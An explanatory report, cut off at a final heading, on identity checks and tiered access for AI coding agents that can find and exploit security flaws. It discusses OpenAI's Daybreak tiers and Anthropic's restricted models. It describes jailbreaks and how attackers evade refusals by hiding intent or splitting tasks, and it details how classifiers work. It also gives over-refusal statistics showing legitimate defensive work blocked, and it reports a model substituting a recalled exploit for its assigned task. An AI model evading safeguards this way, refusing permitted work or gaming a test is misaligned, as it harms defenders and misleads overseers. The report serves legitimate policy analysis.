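# Know-your-customer checks and tiered access for high-capability coding agents

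## What is a frontier coding agent, and why restrict who may use it?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a software task, runs commands and tools, checks the results and continues with little human direction. Frontier coding agents run on the most capable language models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Programmers use them to add features, fix bugs and maintain large codebases. The same agents can find security flaws and write exploits, which are code or procedures that use a flaw to do something the system should not allow. Since early 2026, both companies have restricted access to the strongest of these security abilities according to who the customer is. They use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, to establish a customer's identity, and sometimes intentions, before and during service.

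### From snippet to loop

A coding agent runs the code it writes, reads the error messages and decides what to do next. With a chatbot, the user has to paste the code into a project, run it and come back with a follow-up question. The agent can do these steps itself because a program called a harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, gives the model a command line and access to files. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the output, and the model revises its plan before choosing again. This cycle can go on for hours.

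Security research suits this kind of loop because most guesses about where a flaw lies are wrong, and running the program quickly shows which ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the loop to test Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and prompted the agent, in essence, to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, formed a suspicion, and ran the program to confirm or reject it, adding debugging code where that helped. It then either reported that it had found no bug or wrote a bug report with a working demonstration and steps to reproduce it.

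The researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. To spread the search, they then assigned separate copies of the agent to different files, starting with the highest-rated, and had one more copy filter out reports that were valid but trivial. In almost every case, no human intervened between the initial prompt and the finding.

### One request, two kinds of user

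Suppose a developer asks an agent to find and fix the security flaws in a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. The agent lists the places where outside data enters the program. It guesses that one of them mishandles certain input, writes an input that should trigger the fault, and runs the program on it. If the program crashes or leaks data, the flaw is real. The agent then writes a patch and tries the same input again to check that the program no longer crashes or leaks data.

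An intruder wants every step of this except the patch. The input that triggers the flaw, called a proof of concept, is halfway to an exploit, but the owner also needs it to tell a real flaw from a false alarm and to judge how urgent the repair is. Having the code is also weak evidence that a user is authorized, because anyone can download an open-source project, and the agent can't tell a stolen private repository from one that its owner has opened.

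Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, address this dual-use problem in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They graded requests by how much of an attack the model would perform. A request to check a codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing. A request to scan it for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common web security weaknesses, contributes a little. Adding an instruction to write an exploit for each weakness found makes the contribution "meaningful", and adding another to find exposed machines on the internet and attack them brings it to near-full automation. The two ends of the scale are hardly controversial, but the middle is harder to judge because it also includes much of a security professional's ordinary work. The group judged scanning a codebase and proposing fixes,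 for example, to be quite common among legitimate users.

A user's stated purpose does not help much in identifying attackers. Linder and colleagues asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, copy them, and erase the day's access logs. They wrote two versions of the request that differed only in their opening lines. All three models refused one version and complied with the other. A model that decides this way stops attackers who reveal their intent, but an attacker can get past it by not mentioning that intent.

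The group proposes judging a request by its technical content, weighing the harm it could do against its value to defenders and how often honest users make such requests. This is sounder than trusting the preamble, but the group acknowledges that an attacker can split a large job into small, innocuous requests, none of which contains enough information to justify a refusal. It therefore suggests also considering who the user is, with permissions that widen as verification goes from simple registration to full KYC.

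### What changed in 2026

Ambiguous requests mattered less while the models were poor at exploiting security flaws. As late as March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and came close in 29 other cases.

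A second comparison tested the models on about a thousand open-source projects and scored the results on a five-step severity scale, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten separate, fully patched targets.

The model also found zero-days, flaws unknown to those responsible for fixing them, in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When another computer acknowledged receiving a range of data, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not its start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that a 32-bit subtraction overflowed, making two comparisons that should be mutually exclusive both true. The kernel then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to write through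 a null pointer and crashed. Neither mistake does harm alone, which helps explain why reviewers had missed the combination. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. This may matter more for access than the more technical details, because a shortage of expertise used to limit attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) makes the same point about defence, noting that many flaws survived for years because so few people had the skill to find them.

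Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing. Outsiders could examine only a small fraction of the flaws, because more than 99% were still unpatched when the company published its results. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. In one case, the model found a memory flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit from it.

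Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the dangerous part and keep the rest, but it can still control who uses the model. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those blocks into a complete attack.

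### High, Critical and the rating of Astra

OpenAI reached a similar decision using written thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policy has two levels for cybersecurity. A "hardened" system is one that its makers have fortified against attack.

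| Level | The model can | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Put safeguards against misuse in place before external release, and security controls in place during development |
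| Critical | With tools but no human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use and build working exploits for them; or devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal | Have safeguards during development as well, whatever the release plans, and halt further development until it has specified adequate ones |

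According to OpenAI, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. Two days later, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release but held back its most advanced cyber abilities.

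The headline score behind the rating is the weakest part of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this set too, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process.

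In the more informative supervised trials, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. They could monitor it for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections, though the build lacked some of the public version's defences. When asked to adapt the attack to the official release, it succeeded in 12 more hours. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

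Irregular's outside tests fit the Critical definition less clearly. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and no solution to any of the seven hardest challenges. Two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory are also weak evidence for the "many" in the definition. However, OpenAI's trials allowed access to the public internet, and Irregular's did not. A company unsure how to rate such a model has good reason to choose the higher rating. The definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

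### Safeguards that cannot see the customer

Both companies could in principle serve everyone and rely on two layers of safeguards to stop abuse. One layer is training the model to refuse certain requests. Users attack this layer with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra, the newer model, refused 91.5%, so roughly one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's training.

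The other layer consists of classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests and outputs. At OpenAI, a fast classifier flags any message related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if so. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the output until a further check has run.

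Both layers work from the conversation and the account's behaviour. Neither can verify whether the user owns the code or has a client's permission to attack it, so a setting strict enough to stop an intruder also stops the owner. According to the system card, Astra under the standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits in a test set of useful defensive work. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders, the same model completed 92%. For red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system in order to test it, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The public version still reviews code for security and writes patches, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI expects its checks to interrupt some legitimate jobs that have no obvious connection with security, particularly long-running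 ones.

### Gates, and the way around them

An access gate adds information about the customer that the safeguards lack. User verification ties an account to a real person or registered organization, so the provider can ban, and police can investigate, whoever is behind it. Usage tiers limit how much or how fast a customer may use a service, usually based on payment history. They can slow a mass search for flaws, but they give a paying criminal the same access as a paying hospital. A trusted-access program goes furthest and gives vetted customers capabilities that the general public does not get. Examples include OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gained three levels of access in October 2026.

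Restricting access is partly meant to give defenders more time. Carlini and colleagues recall that fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it breaks, also raised fears of helping attackers and later became a mainstay of defence. They expect language models to follow the same course, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which those who maintain important software can repair it before attackers have equally good tools.

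It can do so only for models that stay on the provider's own servers. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where there is no account to verify or suspend and no provider's classifier to screen the output. A user whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away may switch to such a model, a move known as substitution, and the gate then delays only users without a comparable alternative. The checks burden honest users in either case. The question is whether tying access to identity stops enough abuse to justify that burden, and which kinds of gate, if any, do it best.

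## What can an access gate check, and what can a tier change?

An access gate is the set of checks a provider makes on a customer before and during service. An access tier determines what the customer may do. Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester, a specialist who breaks into systems to find their weak points, and she applies for access to an agent that will write working exploits. The provider has to tell her apart from an intruder who is targeting the same hospital.

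### Checks on the applicant

Most gates start by checking an ID document and the person's face. In April 2025, OpenAI began checking organizations that use its API, the interface through which other programs call its models (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual must show an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI does not accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs. Anthropic began checking some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists several possible triggers for a check, including use of certain capabilities and routine integrity checks.

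The selfie is used to confirm that the person presenting the document is its holder, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. This ties the account to a real person. OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organization, so someone whose account it closes cannot verify another with the same passport. These checks don't show what the person intends, since the tester and the intruder may both hold valid passports.

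For a company, OpenAI may compare the legal name, address and registration or tax number with official records, and ask for proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. This shows that the company exists, but doesn't rule out a company registered a week earlier just to pass the check.

A check need not reveal the user's name to the provider. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the outside firm it uses for proof of age, Yoti, deletes the documents after the check and returns only a pass or a fail. A professional body could vouch for penetration testers in the same way. The provider would then hold less personal data, but it would need that body's help to keep a banned tester from coming back.

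List screening checks the applicant against sanctions lists, countries the provider does not serve and the provider's own record of banned customers. Passing shows only that the applicant has not been listed yet. OpenAI's business review may include "compliance or risk screening", but its guide does not explain the phrase.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its country restrictions to cover a company's owners as well as its location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars a company from using Anthropic's services if companies headquartered in unsupported regions, such as China, own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. The rule covers a software firm in Singapore, for example, if its parent is a holding company that a Chinese firm owns. Anthropic was concerned that the law in such regions can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence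 services wherever they operate. It also feared that these firms would advance their own models through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

These are reasons to distrust a kind of owner, but they are little help in judging an individual customer. The rule would exclude the hospital's tester if her employer had a Chinese parent company, even if her contract was genuine, and it would not exclude an intruder whose company had no such parent. Enforcing it also requires records of every owner up to the ultimate parent, which a registration number alone does not provide.

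Evidence of profession or authorization is closer to what the provider wants to know. An employer's letter or a record of responsibly reported flaws shows that the tester does this work for a living. Her contract with the hospital is better evidence because it makes the attack legitimate, but it covers only the hospital's network during the agreed weeks. The provider would have to examine a new contract for every client and call the hospital to rule out a forgery. With thousands of such customers, the provider will be tempted to check the profession and assume the authorization. An AI company may also lack the expertise to judge credentials, or may compete with the applicant, so an independent accrediting body might judge them better.

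The tester can also sign an attestation, a promise to attack only systems that she owns or has permission to test. An intruder can sign the same promise just as easily, but if he breaks it, his signature shows that he knew the rules and gives the provider clear grounds for closing the account or going to court. OpenAI's request that organizations accurately describe their intended use has much the same strengths and limits.

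Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access to AI systems in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Under their proposal, a developer cannot declare a system educational to avoid the stricter tier that its capabilities call for.

### Checks on the account

The checks described so far cover the tester on the day she applies. Afterwards, her software identifies itself with an API key, a long string of characters, and anyone with a copy can use her permission. A provider can tie the permission to something harder to copy, such as a registered computer or a hardware security key, a small device the user needs to log in. For the most dangerous models, it could require a terminal in a guarded facility. These measures show that a request comes from the right device, but not who is using it. An agent may also keep working for hours after the person who logged in has left.

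The link to a person is even weaker for organizations, because one employee can verify a whole workspace with their passport. OpenAI notes that some products also require the customer to set up approved users.

Monitoring adds evidence of how customers behave. The provider can record how much they use the service, when and from where they log in, what they request and which tools the agent calls. If the tester's account suddenly starts scanning thousands of unrelated networks, the provider has reason to pause it and ask her why. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that developers could restrict users who often trigger safety monitors.

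The content of the requests is the most informative part of the record, but it is also what defenders most want to keep private, since it may include a client's data and unpatched flaws. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it cannot look back over several weeks for a pattern. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, might eventually ease this conflict between monitoring and privacy. Even a complete record would not show whether the hospital had agreed to the test.

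A provider can revoke a customer's access quickly because the model runs on the provider's servers, but it cannot delete an exploit that the customer has already saved. The value of revocation depends on how soon monitoring detects abuse and how hard it is for a banned person to enrol again.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls validating KYC information a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. It contrasts this with the tamer technical task of training a model to refuse harmful requests. The hospital case supports this view. The provider can collect a passport, a clean screening result, a certificate and a signature and still not know whether the hospital has consented, which is the one fact that separates the tester from an intruder.

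### What the provider can vary

A provider that is still unsure about a customer can grant part of the access requested. It can vary the model, the safeguards, the volume of use, the tools and the environment the agent runs in.

The bluntest option is to withhold the model entirely. The provider could instead offer a smaller model that imitates the larger one on defensive tasks, or remove abilities that a security customer does not need, such as those in biology. It is not yet clear whether developers can narrow a model this way and keep it useful.

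A provider can change the safeguards between tiers without changing the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cites Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue works similarly, and under it Astra completes far more defensive requests than the public version. The provider can limit such a change to security work if its classifiers sort requests correctly.

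A volume cap low enough to hinder a mass search for flaws also hinders a team rewriting a large codebase. Providers can instead use high volume to trigger closer checks. Nvidia's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists KYC screening "for users with high output needs". Such screening might catch someone who scans thousands of projects, but probably not someone who needs only one exploit to attack a hospital.

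Tools matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Without a command line, an agent can read code and suspect a flaw, but it cannot run the program to test for it. A provider could also allow a debugger but withhold a network scanner, or prevent the agent from starting other agents. Toh and Jain rate autonomy separately from capability for a similar reason. In their scheme, a system that operates for long periods with delegated authority moves towards the strictest tier, even if its test scores alone would place it lower.

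Limits on the agent's environment can make up for some of what identity checks leave unknown. If the agent runs in a container that can reach only the hospital's network, the provider needs to confirm the hospital's consent only once, and a thief who steals the tester's key cannot use the agent against any other target. Under a stricter arrangement, the provider would run the agent itself and give the customer only a report of the agent's findings.

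### Usage tiers and the $500 customer

Most customers encounter usage tiers long before anyone vets their profession. OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* list the current tiers.

| Provider | Tier | How an organization reaches it | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Being in a supported country or territory | $100 |
| OpenAI | Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 |
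| OpenAI | Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |

The tiers also limit how fast an organization can use a model. On OpenAI's Grow tier, an organization can process 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute with Astra, 40 times the limit on Build. Anthropic has a Custom tier with no monthly cap, and may start new organizations on an Evaluation tier with lower limits than those in the table.

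OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to protect against abuse, share access fairly and keep the load manageable, but its example of abuse is an attacker who floods the API with requests to overload it. Such limits protect the service from its customers and protect third parties only incidentally.

A payment history is weak evidence of intent. It shows that the customer has a working means of payment and was willing to spend $500. The customer gets $500 worth of usage in return, so the money is not a fee. A security firm would spend that much in its ordinary work, and so would a criminal who hopes to extort far more from a hospital. A fact about a customer helps distinguish abusers from honest customers only if it is more common in one group than in the other. If 60% of each group reaches the $500 threshold, reaching it does not change the odds of abuse.

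The limits are also high compared with the cost of an attack. OpenAI's top monthly limit would pay for at least ten searches like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

Payment thresholds make it more expensive to run hundreds of throwaway accounts, and a card leaves a trail for investigators, although a stolen card leads them to its owner instead of the abuser. Time may filter out abusers better than money. Anthropic used to move customers to higher tiers for credit purchases of $5 to $400, according to an older version of its *Rate limits*. Now no deposit or purchase does that, as Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* explains. An abuser has to use the service for a while without getting into trouble, though a patient one can do so with harmless work.

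OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have dropped the waiting period for its top tier. That tier once required $1,000 and a 30-day wait, according to a user in the forum thread *What is tier system in one ai*, but an organization now moves up automatically when its purchases reach the threshold. Spending does not unlock every model, because OpenAI keeps rate limits separate from model access.

### From structured access to differential access

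The idea behind these controls is older than the agents. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, described an alternative to publishing AI systems openly, in which developers keep the system and let people use it without giving them a copy. The developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying it or reverse engineering it (working out its design in order to copy it). The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while preserving access to safe ones. Monitoring, throttling and revocation depend on the developer keeping the system in this way.

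Structured access is mainly about what to withhold. In 2025, researchers proposed an extension for cybersecurity, differential access, which also considers whom to help. They argued that developers tended to judge a capability by its possible misuse, without systematically asking which defenders could safely adopt it. They gave developers three options:

- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer encourages wide use, for instance through open release, early access or discounts.
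- **Manage access.** For medium-risk capabilities, it admits selected defenders, with KYC checks and finer control over what each may do.
- **Deny by default.** For the highest-risk capabilities, it admits only a select few, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring.

The choice depends on the developer's goal, the model's capability and the defender. The proposal measures capability on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and a model's rating is its highest score in any area of cybersecurity. Defenders are assessed on maturity (how secure they are and how well they can use the tools) and criticality (how much depends on them). The baseline requirements include moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour and a way to oversee how staff use the model.

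In an illustrative three-tier version, operating system makers and other defenders that score high on both measures get the full model with minimal safeguards. Security researchers and smaller vendors can develop proof-of-concept exploits but not plan a full attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. The hospital's tester would probably belong in the middle tier. The hospital itself is critical but may lack the staff to use the tools, so it might benefit more if the developer equipped the vendors that protect it.

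Most of these criteria do not measure intent. Maturity and criticality indicate how much good the access would do and how easily an attacker could steal it from the customer. Only the clean history is evidence of what the customer means to do, and it covers only what others have already noticed. The criteria also favour large, established firms. According to the proposal, tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and strict denial can weaken security because attackers may obtain similar tools elsewhere while defenders go without.

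### When abusers are rare

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are abusers. The gate rejects 90% of the abusers and 2% of the honest applicants. These figures are illustrative, and many providers would be pleased with those rejection rates.

The gate rejects 90 abusers and admits 10. It also rejects 2% of the 99,900 honest applicants, or 1,998 people. Of the 2,088 people it rejects, only about 4% are abusers:

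90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) ≈ 0.043

The share is low because honest applicants outnumber abusers by 999 to 1. Even a small error rate among honest applicants therefore produces far more rejections than a high detection rate among abusers. With 1,000 abusers in the same pool, the share would be about 31%.

A rejection is therefore poor grounds for accusing an applicant of abuse. Honest people fail for reasons such as a blurred photo or an expired passport. One OpenAI customer, posting on the company's forum as ryanlldridge, failed after submitting a screen capture of an ID, and the organization could not try again. The gate still lowered the share of abusers, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,800 of those admitted.

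The provider could add a more expensive check, such as an interview and a call to the client, for a smaller tier of customers who want help with exploits. Suppose that 2,000 honest customers apply for this tier, along with all 10 remaining abusers, because they want exploits. The stricter check rejects 90% of the abusers and 5% of the honest applicants. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the results of applying the same check to everyone the entry gate admitted.

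| Check | Honest applicants | Honest rejected | Abusers rejected | Abusers admitted | Abusers among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry gate, all applicants | 99,900 | 1,998 | 90 | 10 | 4.3% |
| Closer check, small tier only | 2,000 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Closer check, everyone admitted | 97,902 | 4,895 | 9 | 1 | 0.2% |

Either way, one abuser gets access to the exploit tools. Limiting the closer check to the small tier avoids rejecting about 4,800 honest people. If each check costs $200, it also cuts the total cost from $19.6 million to about $400,000. The smaller pool helps because abusers are more concentrated in it, at about one in 200.

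The result depends on the closer check using different evidence from the entry gate. If the 10 abusers got past the entry gate with good forgeries, and the closer check relies on the same papers, it might catch three instead of nine and leave seven with access to exploits. Abusers would find it harder to get past a call to the hospital than another look at the passport. All 10 also keep their ordinary access from the entry gate, so the closer check protects the hospital only if they cannot do the same damage with that access.

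## How do the AI companies' trusted-access programs work?

OpenAI and Anthropic let vetted customers use their models with some cyber safeguards lifted, and both ask for more proof as the permitted work gets closer to a real attack. OpenAI started with anyone who could prove their identity and later added more restricted levels. Anthropic first gave its strongest model to about 50 organizations it chose, and did not let others apply for models of that class until October 2026.

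### OpenAI's program from February to August

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company might reroute a request to the older GPT-5.2 if its classifiers mistook ordinary security work for an attack. Pilot members could keep using GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also invited security teams to express interest in a separate, invite-only program with more permissive models. Members of either program still had to follow the usage rules, which prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorization.

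In April, OpenAI set out to expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher levels for customers willing to give more proof that they were defenders. Customers at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer requests. This model could also examine compiled software for flaws or malware without the source code. OpenAI also gave the model to government testing bodies in the US and the UK to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

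OpenAI's April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), committed the company to "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it warned that customers who have zero data retention or who reach its models through another company's platform might face limits, because it can see less of what they do.

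By May the program had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with a user's request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. On default settings, GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on.

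The user then asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused this time, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at the top level, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a local test server. Neither prompt mentioned permission to attack anything, so at the top level the customer's account had to substitute for evidence of authorization in the prompt.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more skilled. OpenAI offered a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. According to CyberMaterial, it released an improved version in June to only about 30 partners.

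On 10 August, OpenAI reorganized the program, which it now calls Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI recommended it to most defenders. Daybreak Red added models trained for cybersecurity, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI also let firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their security products and services.

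### What Blue and Red give with the GPT-6 models

The tiers have kept their names since August, but the models they give access to have changed. This is how they stood in late November, according to OpenAI's program guide for customers.

| Access | General models with fewer refusals | Cyber models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | None | Secure coding, code review, patching |
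| Blue | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None | Triage of flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| Red | All of Blue's, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval | Authorized penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development |

OpenAI still recommends Blue as the starting point for most security teams, but Blue no longer lowers refusals on the company's strongest models. A Blue customer who selects GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as the general public. The Astra system card's high completion rates under Blue therefore describe a combination OpenAI does not currently offer, though it says it is working on one. For now, a hospital's security team has to choose between the strongest model and the fewest refusals, unless it qualifies for Red.

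OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to only a select group of Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and turned 948 of them into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Approved organizations can use it through the API only from internet addresses on an allowlist, and customers with zero data retention must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

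After a customer is approved, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and the user then turns it on for a request. In the Codex app, the user's toggle is off by default, so an approved company's routine coding stays under the standard safeguards. In the API, a request to an older model gets the highest level available to the project unless the request specifies one. OpenAI reversed this default with GPT-6.1 Terra.

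OpenAI can also tighten the safeguards for a suspicious account instead of cutting off its access. It trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk than from the public.

### Removing the classifiers or retraining the model

OpenAI published a test in August that helps explain why it needs separate cyber models at all. It gave its models requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a system or joining several exploits into a chain, and measured how often they complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives four results:

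| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows compare the same model with and without its classifiers. Removing them raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so GPT-5.6 Sol's own training to refuse must have stopped nearly all the other requests. OpenAI overcame those refusals only by training a different model. The result for GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that training a model to refuse less takes some effort, since security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too often.

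The classifiers may still be useful, because turning off either safeguard makes no difference while the other stays on. Measuring how much the classifiers stop on their own would require testing GPT-5.6-Cyber with them switched on, and OpenAI published no such result. The rate in that test could be close to 95% or close to 1.5%.

The tests of Astra suggest that the safeguards Blue lifts matter much more for some requests. Under Blue, Astra completed most of the useful defensive requests for proof-of-concept exploits that the standard safeguards had blocked. Both the model and the requests differ from those in the August test, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, classifiers plausibly block much of the middle range of security work, which the model would otherwise help with, while training makes the model refuse the requests closest to an attack.

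If so, the provider can open the middle range to a user by changing an account setting, and can reverse the change in moments. For the most dangerous work, the provider needs a second model that rarely refuses, and anyone who takes over an account with access to that model can use it. OpenAI therefore has good reason to apply its strictest account checks to Red.

A completion rate records whether the model responded, not whether the exploit worked, so it is weak evidence of skill. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding serious new flaws. But Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench when each attempt had a limit of 300 turns, although the gap narrowed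 at 600. A team that mainly needs good reports may therefore get worse ones by moving to Red.

The completion rate doesn't distinguish between helping a defender and helping an intruder. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three configurations refused. A tester and an intruder could both send this prompt, and a model that completes 95% of such requests will complete nearly all of them for an impostor as well. The rate also doesn't measure how often defenders make such requests, and many hospital security teams may never need to.

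### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

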